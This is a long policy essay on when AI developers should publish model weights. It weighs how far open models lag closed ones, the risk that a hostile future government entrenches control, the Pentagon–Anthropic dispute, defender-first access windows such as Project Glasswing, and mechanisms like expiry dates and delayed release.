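Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long a leading developer has before a substitute appears. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the earliest closed model with a score similar to the open model's.

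Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and has a separate version for hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach scores that frontier models had set earlier on general benchmarks. Lyptus Research's study of task length, described by The Decoder, used 291 hacking tasks.

| Measured by | Date | Field | Gap between open and closed models |
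|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks and just under 7 on simulated networks, for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, for GLM-5.3 |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

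AISI had found a gap in hacking of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its figures show the gap narrowing. Epoch's later figure is slightly larger, but Epoch used a different index and a different open model, so its figure doesn't show that the gap widened again. The gap in general ability seems to have stayed at around three or four months since late 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring such trends with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own era.

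The best open model AISI tested matched closed models from February at most, and AISI said it could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. It describes the remaining gap between open and closed models as a short period in which defenders can prepare. These results don't fully support Uren (2026), who argued a few weeks earlier, in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was too late to keep strong hacking abilities from attackers.

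### From months to a probability

The value of s depends on the average gap, the length of the wait and how much the gap varies. Suppose substitutes for a leading model take 5.5 months to appear on average. If they always take between 4 and 7 months, with every date in that range equally likely, there is no chance that one appears during a three-month wait. If a substitute is instead equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance within three months is 42 percent. With perfect information, holding becomes worse than immediate release after 6.4 months in the first case and 8.6 months in the second. We can't tell from the averages in the table which case is closer to the truth.

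The measurements also compare scores, while an attacker needs a model that is good enough for a particular task, which is how Commey defines a substitute. Commey points out that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a break-in unaided. By the time average scores catch up, an attacker who needs only moderate skill may have had a substitute for months, while one who needs the very best model may still lack one. None of the figures covers biology, and AISI explicitly warns against inferring other abilities from its hacking results.

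Publication is only one route to a substitute. People can also steal weights, train a model on a hosted model's outputs, or buy access through an intermediary. In Commey's model, the yearly rates of independent routes add up, so the chance of getting a substitute is higher than the chance that anyone publishes one. That chance also varies by actor, since a state agency can try several routes and a small hospital may have none.

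Finally, the gap reflects what developers chose to publish in the past. RedMonk notes that Meta never released the weights of its Behemoth model, and a change of strategy at two or three Chinese companies could lengthen the gap greatly. And if closed models improve twice as fast, open models that stay six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

A developer should therefore estimate s for the ability it is worried about and use that estimate to choose how long to study the model. Suppose a quick test takes one month and is right 75 percent of the time, while a thorough study takes a year and is right 95 percent of the time. The early benefits of release are worth 1 for every six months until somebody publishes, and a substitute is equally likely to appear at any moment. If a substitute takes six months on average, the quick test beats immediate release by about 1.6, and the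 thorough study is worse than immediate release by about 0.3. If it takes ten years on average, both beat immediate release by about 1.9, with the thorough study slightly ahead. Hacking looks more like the first case. Biology could be closer to the second if developers keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish.

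## Who will hold the controls later?

The worked example gives holding back the weights a value of 6 on the assumption that whoever decides later will share the aims of today's developer. An election, a coup or the sale of the company can put someone with different aims in charge. The value of the option to decide later depends on what its future holder will do with it, so it may be much less than 6 and can even be negative.

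### A successor with other aims

A successor can do damage without clinging to power. Suppose the person who decides in the second period would privately gain R from keeping the model exclusive, and gives that gain the same weight as the public benefit. If the defences hold, publishing is worth 10 to the public, so the successor publishes if R is below 10, and holding keeps its full value of 6. If R is above 10, the successor never publishes, and holding is worth nothing.

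If u is the chance of a successor who will never publish, holding is worth 6(1 − u), which is better than releasing now if u is below about 0.63. A careless successor, who publishes regardless of the evidence, does less damage because doing so is still worth 1.2. Holding is still better if the chance of such a successor is below 0.79.

In the three-action example, the worst case is a successor who centralizes control regardless of the evidence, which has a value of −2.2. Quasi-option value is never negative for a planner who will also make the later decision, because that planner can always leave an option unused, but nobody can guarantee that a successor will do the same. Someone who expects the next government to centralize regardless would be better off if it didn't have the option, and may be willing to accept some loss to remove it.

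### The chance of a hostile government, and of being stuck with it

A more dangerous successor is one who can't be voted out. Call a government hostile if it would use control over AI to keep itself in power. Let g be the chance that a hostile government inherits control of frontier AI during the wait, and let k be the chance that, once it has, nobody can remove it before its control becomes entrenched. The lock-in probability is then

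h = gk.

With g = 0.3 and k = 0.5, h is 0.15. Holding is worth 6 − 16 × 0.15 = 3.6, more than the 2.2 from releasing now. With g = 0.5 and k = 0.6, h is 0.30 and holding is worth only 1.2, so releasing is better. Like the payoffs, these probabilities are invented.

The second result depends on release preventing entrenchment almost completely. At h = 0.30, releasing is better only if the counterweight effect, e, is above two thirds. The table gives the value of k below which holding is better, for three values of e. The lowest value of e, 0.24, is the illustrative estimate from the discussion of what release insures against.

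| Chance of a hostile government (g) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | any k | any k |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

People can easily overestimate g by confusing a hostile government with one they voted against. If two evenly matched parties each treat a win by the other as a hostile takeover, each will put g near 0.5. If k is 0.6 and the party in office is fully confident that release would work as a counterweight, it will conclude that it must act before the election. Either party would then be making a permanent choice because it feared a government that would probably have left office at the end of its term.

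People can just as easily underestimate k by relying on the record of ordinary elections. Most governments in established democracies leave office when they lose, but k concerns only the hostile ones, which try hardest to stay.

Both figures also depend on the length of the wait. An American developer that begins a six-month study in December 2026 will very probably finish it under the same president, so g depends on how that president behaves. For a three-year study, g depends on the 2028 election as well.

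### When today's government is the worse one

Every government trusts itself, so the argument for binding a dangerous successor will always appeal to whoever is in power. But the current government may be worse than its successor. If a hostile government is already in control, g is 1 and h equals k. Holding is then still better as long as k is below 0.24, even if release would remove all danger of lock-in. So if a bad government will probably leave in time, it is better to wait than to release the weights.

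Today's government may instead be careless and press developers to publish at once. Holding the weights back is better as long as the chance of a careless successor is below 0.79, so a slightly better than one-in-five chance of a careful successor is enough to justify leaving the choice open.

Once model weights are published, no later government can make them private again, even if it has good reasons to. If control is centralized instead, and the current government loses office before it can entrench itself, a better successor inherits the controlling agency and can dissolve it. The successor may not want to, because it will think the agency is now in safe hands, and the agency may then pass intact to someone worse. People who distrust the current government therefore have reason to oppose centralization now, even if they would support it under a government they trusted.

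### How governments bind their successors

Economists first studied this problem in public debt. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, modelled a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a government wanting more will replace it. The conservatives can't change their successor's preferences, but they can borrow. The successor then has to raise taxes to service the debt, which makes further spending more painful, so it spends less than it would have liked. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each held power throughout. The conservatives borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power, but only if they are more "stubborn" than their successor, meaning roughly that they care more about getting their preferred level of spending.

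In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, Alesina and Tabellini (1990) considered parties that alternate in office and disagree about which of two public goods to buy. Each borrows to buy more of its favourite while in office, because the repayments may come out of the other party's budget. If a party has a 40 percent chance of re-election and places no value on its rival's favourite, there is a 60 percent chance that repaying the debt will cut only spending that the party doesn't value. Debt therefore rises above the level that a planner for the whole society would choose, and it rises further when the parties disagree more or the government is less likely to win again.

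A government can constrain its successor with debt, which makes the successor's plans more expensive, or by writing obstacles into law. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups in power design agencies to survive their opponents, even though this makes the agencies work worse. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) lists the methods Moe described, including very detailed statutes, professional staff who will defend their own autonomy, limits on political oversight and a larger role for the courts.

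These methods work only where laws are hard to repeal. In the United States, many people can block a new law, so an agency already established by law is fairly safe. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can change the law. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo what their predecessors built in. This suggests a lower k in such countries for any control that rests on law alone. It is weak evidence about a government that controls the data centres and can resist a change in the law.

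Moe thought that political uncertainty leads groups to insulate their policies. De Figueiredo found that whether a group does this depends on how often it expects to win. In his game, two groups come to power at random, and each can overturn the other's programme. The first time a group takes office, it can insulate its programme, which then lasts forever but delivers only a share α of its normal benefit. Both groups insulate if α is high enough, and neither does if it is very low. In between, only the group that seldom wins insulates, because it has more to lose when its rival returns to power.

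Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose each term counts for 0.9 of the one before, two programmes running side by side each deliver half their normal benefit, and the rival overturns whatever it can but doesn't insulate. A group that wins 20 percent of the time should insulate if its programme would keep at least 44 percent of its value. For a group that wins 80 percent of the time, the threshold is 90 percent. De Figueiredo's examples fit this pattern. American environmentalists and consumer groups, who were rarely in power, accepted heavily constrained agencies. Broadcasters faced little opposition in the 1920s and got a radio regulator with far fewer constraints.

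Publishing weights is an extreme form of insulation, since no later government can repeal it. By de Figueiredo's reasoning, people who expect to be out of power for a long time should be the most eager to insulate their policies and should accept the greatest losses to do so. But his game counts only the benefits to the two groups, while misuse of a published model harms everyone. A release that makes sense for a group with poor electoral prospects may therefore still be a mistake for society.

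In the same theory, if the two programmes can coexist, each group may leave the other's alone because it expects to need the same tolerance later. Such restraint is easiest when elections are close. With the discounting above, evenly matched groups will cooperate if each gets at least 55 percent of the full benefit when both programmes run. If one group wins 80 percent of the time, it has less to fear from retaliation, and the threshold rises to 82 percent.

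De Figueiredo's groups always get another chance to win, but entrenchment removes that chance. Suppose a group that overturns its rival's programme then has a 50 percent chance of staying in power forever. Evenly matched groups now cooperate only if each gets at least 77.5 percent of the full benefit. If AI makes entrenchment easier, it also weakens one of the main reasons rivals have to respect each other's institutions.

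### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

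The company refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Department could choose other contractors, but called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department made the designation formal in March.

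The Department's supporters say the armed forces can't rely on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, a local news outlet, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei replies that the law has not kept up. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law gives limited protection if the law is out of date, and even less if a later government can change it.

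The courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Department may choose its own suppliers. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that an appeal was likely. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Lin's ruling remained in effect and that the dissenting judge thought the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as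 a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

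This is weak evidence about g. An elected government that wants to decide for itself how its armed forces use a product isn't necessarily planning to stay in power illegally. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is more worrying, since a hostile government could use the same law against any company that refused to help it. Two Democratic senators objected to that threat in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, arguing that Congress passed the law to deal with emergencies and protect national security.

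The case is better evidence about k. A company sued the government and won a ruling that blocked some of the government's measures, which would not happen under an entrenched regime. But that ruling took six months, and the parallel case was still unresolved after eight months. By the time a court rules on a government's treatment of one generation of models, the government could be using the next.

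The dispute also shows a drawback of using open weights as insurance. Publishing a model gives citizens a copy that a hostile government can't take away, but it also lets that government use the model without a supplier's consent. The Department had to negotiate because Anthropic could refuse to sign. If Claude had been an open model, the Department could have used it for surveillance or weapons without asking anyone. Even so, Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract. Judge Lin noted that the company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model. Competition also weakens a supplier's refusal, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

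### A private request about cryptography

The Pentagon dispute was largely public, but the government kept another intervention secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Interstice (2026), reposting the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

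On 5 December the two main companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The government had a serious reason for its request, since intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

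A request leaves companies more freedom than an order, so this was far from a takeover. The secrecy matters more for k, because courts can't review an arrangement that nobody has brought before them, and voters can't punish officials for one they have never heard of. A later government with worse aims could use the same private channels, and outsiders might not find out until its control was hard to reverse.

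### A new Congress and three bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, while Donald Trump's presidential term runs until January 2029. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. These should lower k somewhat by making it harder for the executive to misuse AI unnoticed. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

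Divided government also preserves existing policy. De Figueiredo extends his game to cases where a group must control several institutions at once to change policy. With three institutions and even, independent odds of winning each, a group has a one-in-eight chance of gaining full control in any given election, so a policy its rivals put in place has an 87.5 percent chance of surviving. Real elections for the presidency and the two houses aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But a law on AI that passes is likely to last, and a later president will use the powers it grants.

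Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would use that power:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government could therefore stop a release simply by not approving it.
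- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, would set up evaluations and allow the government to block a model, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. That leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever runs the regulator.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

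Under all three bills, the power to block a model would belong to a department that answers to the president. An independent commission might not reduce the president's control much, now that the Supreme Court has let the president fire members of such bodies at will. A hostile president would probably find the approval requirement most useful, since it could be used to keep a disfavoured company waiting unless the law set deadlines and required reasons. A careless president could misuse it by approving everything. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which would protect better against a careless federal government than a hostile one.

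The president who signs such a law may also not be the one who uses it most. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, a few months before the next president takes office. Members of Congress deciding whether to support it should therefore think less about how Trump would use these powers than about the range of people who might succeed him.

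### Governments abroad

American elections, courts and statutes can't remove a foreign government. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of lock-in at home and, independently, a 10 percent chance that a foreign government entrenches its control over AI and does as much harm. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235. Holding the weights back is then worth 2.24, barely more than the 2.2 from releasing them now, assuming release would prevent both outcomes.

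Release probably wouldn't prevent both kinds of lock-in, because a foreign dictatorship would get the same model as its citizens and have far more chips to run it on. If release prevented only the domestic lock-in, it would be worth 2.2 − 0.10 × 10 = 1.2, and holding would be clearly better. Hosted access lets a company refuse to serve a foreign government. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that had published its weights couldn't cut them off. But hosted access can't stop a foreign government from stealing the weights or building its own model.

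The calculation is different for people outside the United States. A hospital in Kenya that relies on an American company's hosted model can't vote in American elections and is unlikely to win in an American court. The American government can cut it off even if that government is neither hostile to its own citizens nor entrenched at home, as it briefly did to foreign users of Fable 5 in June. For such users, g and k understate the danger of dependence, and a copy of the weights protects them against an ordinary American government as well as a hostile one. Releasing the weights could therefore be a sensible precaution for people abroad even if it is a mistake for Americans, who can still vote their government out.

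## Is there a workable middle course?

A developer that restricts a model can promise to publish the weights later, and a government that takes control of AI can promise to give up that control later. Either promise offers a middle course between the two permanent choices, but only if the delay is useful and someone can enforce the promise. Most formal work on release policy studies the delay and assumes the promise will be kept.

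### Four policies and three groups of people

In Commey's model, a developer has already trained a useful but dangerous AI system and must choose among four policies. One is a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders get the system before everyone else does.

| Policy | What the developer does | One-time charge for irreversible losses | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | 0 | −1.459 |
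| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes weights with safeguards | 0.38, due at publication | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with almost no safeguards | 0.52 | −1.955 |

Controlled access here means one developer's restrictions on one model, not centralized control.

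Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove safeguards and will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. In the baseline, safeguards on open weights deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 percent less effective.

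Commey scores a policy by adding up its yearly benefits minus its yearly harm, with later years discounted at a rate of 0.35, and then subtracting the one-time charge. For safeguarded open weights, the benefits are worth 0.34 a year, sophisticated adversaries do 0.36 of harm, and opportunists do 0.236. That is a net loss of 0.256 a year, or 0.73 over all future years, and the charge of 0.38 brings the score to −1.11. All these inputs are illustrative, so the exercise is useful for seeing which of them change the ranking.

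### Who finds a substitute first

Restricting a model delays people only until they find a substitute. Suppose a group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so that the search takes 1/λ years on average. If it succeeds after T years and has access from then on, the discounted value of that access is e^(−ρT)/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

A = (1/ρ) ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) e^(−ρt) dt = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

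Under restriction, a group's discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they get the equivalent of 2.09 and 1.90 years of access. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86 years, a gain of 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

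The result doesn't establish whether release is a good idea. Opportunistic attackers would seldom find a substitute on their own, so they get almost the full benefit of a release. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. Biology may be closer to this case, since a vaccine laboratory can apply for access to a restricted model and a terrorist group can't.

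### When a head start works

A defender-first window succeeds only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish that work, λ the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish at time t, with adversaries still searching, is proportional to μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt). Adding this up over the window gives

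P(success) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries three months (λ = 4). A one-year window succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Extending it barely helps, because even an endless window would succeed one time in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance of success to about 20 percent. At the baseline rates, where defenders need less than five months on average, a 1.72-year window succeeds 72 percent of the time.

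The formula suggests that windows work better for hacking than for biology. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence against new pathogens and a substitute for the model each take five years on average. A two-year window would then succeed 28 percent of the time, and an endless one only 50 percent of the time. A head start long enough to be useful in biology would be hard to distinguish from permanent restriction.

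### What the ranking depends on

In the baseline case, the best window, 1.72 years, does slightly better than immediate safeguarded release, and both do much better than permanent control. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

He also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6 percent of them, the window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These are shares of the combinations he chose to test, not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access did best in 32.3 percent of combinations with wider input ranges and in 7.7 percent with narrower ones.

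The baseline penalizes open release for being irreversible but does not penalize control. Without the penalties on release, even minimally restricted weights would score −1.435, slightly better than control. The best window would also shrink to zero, because much of its advantage in the baseline comes from postponing the penalty. After 1.72 years of discounting, a penalty of 0.38 counts as only 0.21.

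Commey varies the permanent penalty on control from 0 to 0.65 to account for dangers such as political capture. Control is the best policy in 25.8 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7 percent in the highest. Part of this penalty also applies to a window, because the developer keeps control while it lasts. In his formula, the share is 45 percent for a 1.72-year window. If everything else stays at the baseline, immediate safeguarded release is better than any window once the permanent penalty on control exceeds about 0.11, which is less than a third of the penalty on release.

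That calculation assumes that publication completely removes the danger from control (a counterweight effect, e, of 1). If e is 0.24, as in the earlier illustration, the break-even cost rises to about 0.45. Fear of entrenchment alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a window.

In Commey's model, the developer sets the length of the window at the start and can't change it in response to new information. The model therefore leaves out quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to learn more before making an irreversible choice. A developer that could cancel publication after finding that society's defences were failing would do better than these scores suggest, so the scores understate the case for waiting if the wait is informative. They also can't be used to work out how long the wait should last.

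### Project Glasswing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines release timing in the case of hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model doesn't remove the attacker's lead.

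Their estimates of each step's weekly chance of success show why a head start helps. If both sides have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker is ready after about 11.7 weeks on average and the defender ships a patch after 13.2. If both have the stronger Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready after 7.1 weeks and the patch ships after 10.2. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks, before the attacker is ready at 11.7.

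In their main case, the best window is 24 weeks. A window of some length was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations in which they varied the estimates. But the estimates came from GPT-5.1 playing five imaginary security experts, and the length depends on a cost of delay that the researchers had to choose. They also assume that attackers get nothing better until the window closes. If a substitute takes six months on average and can appear at any moment, attackers have a 60 percent chance of getting one within 24 weeks.

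On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a head start of this kind, Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The company's stated reason was that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (Anthropic).

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large firms in the project with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

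The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using, while the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes. Early access clearly helped these firms find flaws, but it is too soon to say whether it prevented attacks.

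Fixing flaws was much slower outside the large firms. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, about nine in ten of which had not yet reached a maintainer. In Commey's terms, μ was low for volunteers even though the model found flaws quickly. Paying more people to write and test patches might therefore help volunteers more than a longer window would.

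A window also protects some people more than others. Mosk found that independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported fewer flaws in the participating firms' products and more in other companies' code. This shift spread some of the benefit. Anthropic also widened the project, announcing about 150 new participants on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a hosted model of the same class, to the public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that this came less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Vetted partners got a separate model, Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic planned to lift some of its safeguards (Axios, 2026). Anthropic never published the weights, so Glasswing is evidence about a head start but not about the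 open release that follows one in Commey's model.

CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos during the restricted period, a kind of leak that Commey leaves out. Hosted access, like tiered release, limits the damage from such leaks, but it doesn't suit defenders who must keep their data on their own machines.

Defenders also need a reason to use their head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who search the bank's software for the same flaws. Making the bank liable for harm leads it to repair more, but an attacker who expects repairs will hurry. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability is sometimes best. A longer head start justifies the same or greater liability, because the bank can respond while the attacker is shut out. If search tools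 improve for both sides, staged access becomes the best policy in more cases, but the best head start doesn't necessarily get longer.

### Will the developer publish?

Commey and Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer opens access on the promised date. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) models a profit-seeking firm that has made no such promise. In each period, the firm can either publish its AI model, which can't be undone, or keep it closed and decide again later. While the model stays closed, the firm earns money from selling access but misses the improvements that outside developers would have made.

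In Habibi's analysis, a firm is more likely to keep its model closed if the model is far ahead of the open alternatives. His data on major releases fit this. Each additional ten points of lead on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish the weights. Medium-sized firms have the most reason to publish, because a small firm needs the revenue from selling access, and a firm that already owns most of the products that could use the model gains little from outside help.

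A firm like this will often publish only after open models have nearly caught up. By then, publication adds little danger and little protection against a monopoly. The firm can choose whether to publish and will do so when it is profitable, so society can't count on publication as insurance against centralized control.

OpenAI completed a staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the full weights.

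During the delay, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the full GPT-2 model and watched how people used the smaller ones. Researchers at Cornell University found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model's. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Other researchers showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. But OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

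OpenAI had written in August that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan. The delay therefore had quasi-option value, even though the company ended up publishing as intended. But others could easily build the same model, which limited that value. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had also replicated it and intended to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI.

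Larger models came out before November, but OpenAI kept to its original schedule to give others an example of a complete staged release. Little was at stake, because GPT-2 was too weak for a few extra months to matter much either way. The episode shows that a company can keep such a promise under those conditions, but it's weak evidence that a company whose closed model earns billions of dollars would do the same.

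### Making control easier to give up

A middle course can include ways to end centralized control, though no way to recall published weights. All the mechanisms below need a court, a legislature or a rival that can force a reluctant holder to comply. Lawmakers should therefore build them in when they first grant control, since they may be unable to impose them later.

An **expiry date** ends a power unless lawmakers renew it, so the power no longer continues by default. Suppose, with invented figures, that any bill on AI has a 20 percent chance of passing in each two-year Congress. A permanent power then has an 80 percent chance of surviving each Congress, while one that expires every two years has a 20 percent chance. In practice, renewal is usually easier than repeal because the people who hold the power will lobby to keep it. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot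 Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

To be credible, an expiry date needs a renewal vote that the holder can't control. The date is also more credible if the holder would find it hard to carry on illegally after it passes. The imagined national agency could ignore the date more easily if it owned its data centres than if it leased them from several companies under contracts that ended on the same day.

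Under **delayed release by default**, the weights become public after a fixed period unless an outside reviewer finds that the danger is still too great. The developer can't keep them private by doing nothing. In the original worked example, this policy is worth 6 if the reviewer is perfectly accurate, while always publishing after one period is worth 1.2. If the developer keeps full discretion, holding is worth 6(1 − u), where u is the chance of a successor who will never publish. Automatic release without a reviewer is better than discretion only if u is above 0.8.

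Most of the value comes from the reviewer, who must be independent of both the developer and anyone who wants the model for themselves. The developer must also be unable to withhold the weights, so it could deposit an encrypted copy and divide the key among five custodians, any three of whom could unlock it. If each has a separate 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure to refuse, the release fails about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single custodian. But five custodians in one country may all give in to the same government. Any three could also publish the weights too early, which makes the arrangement a poor choice for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

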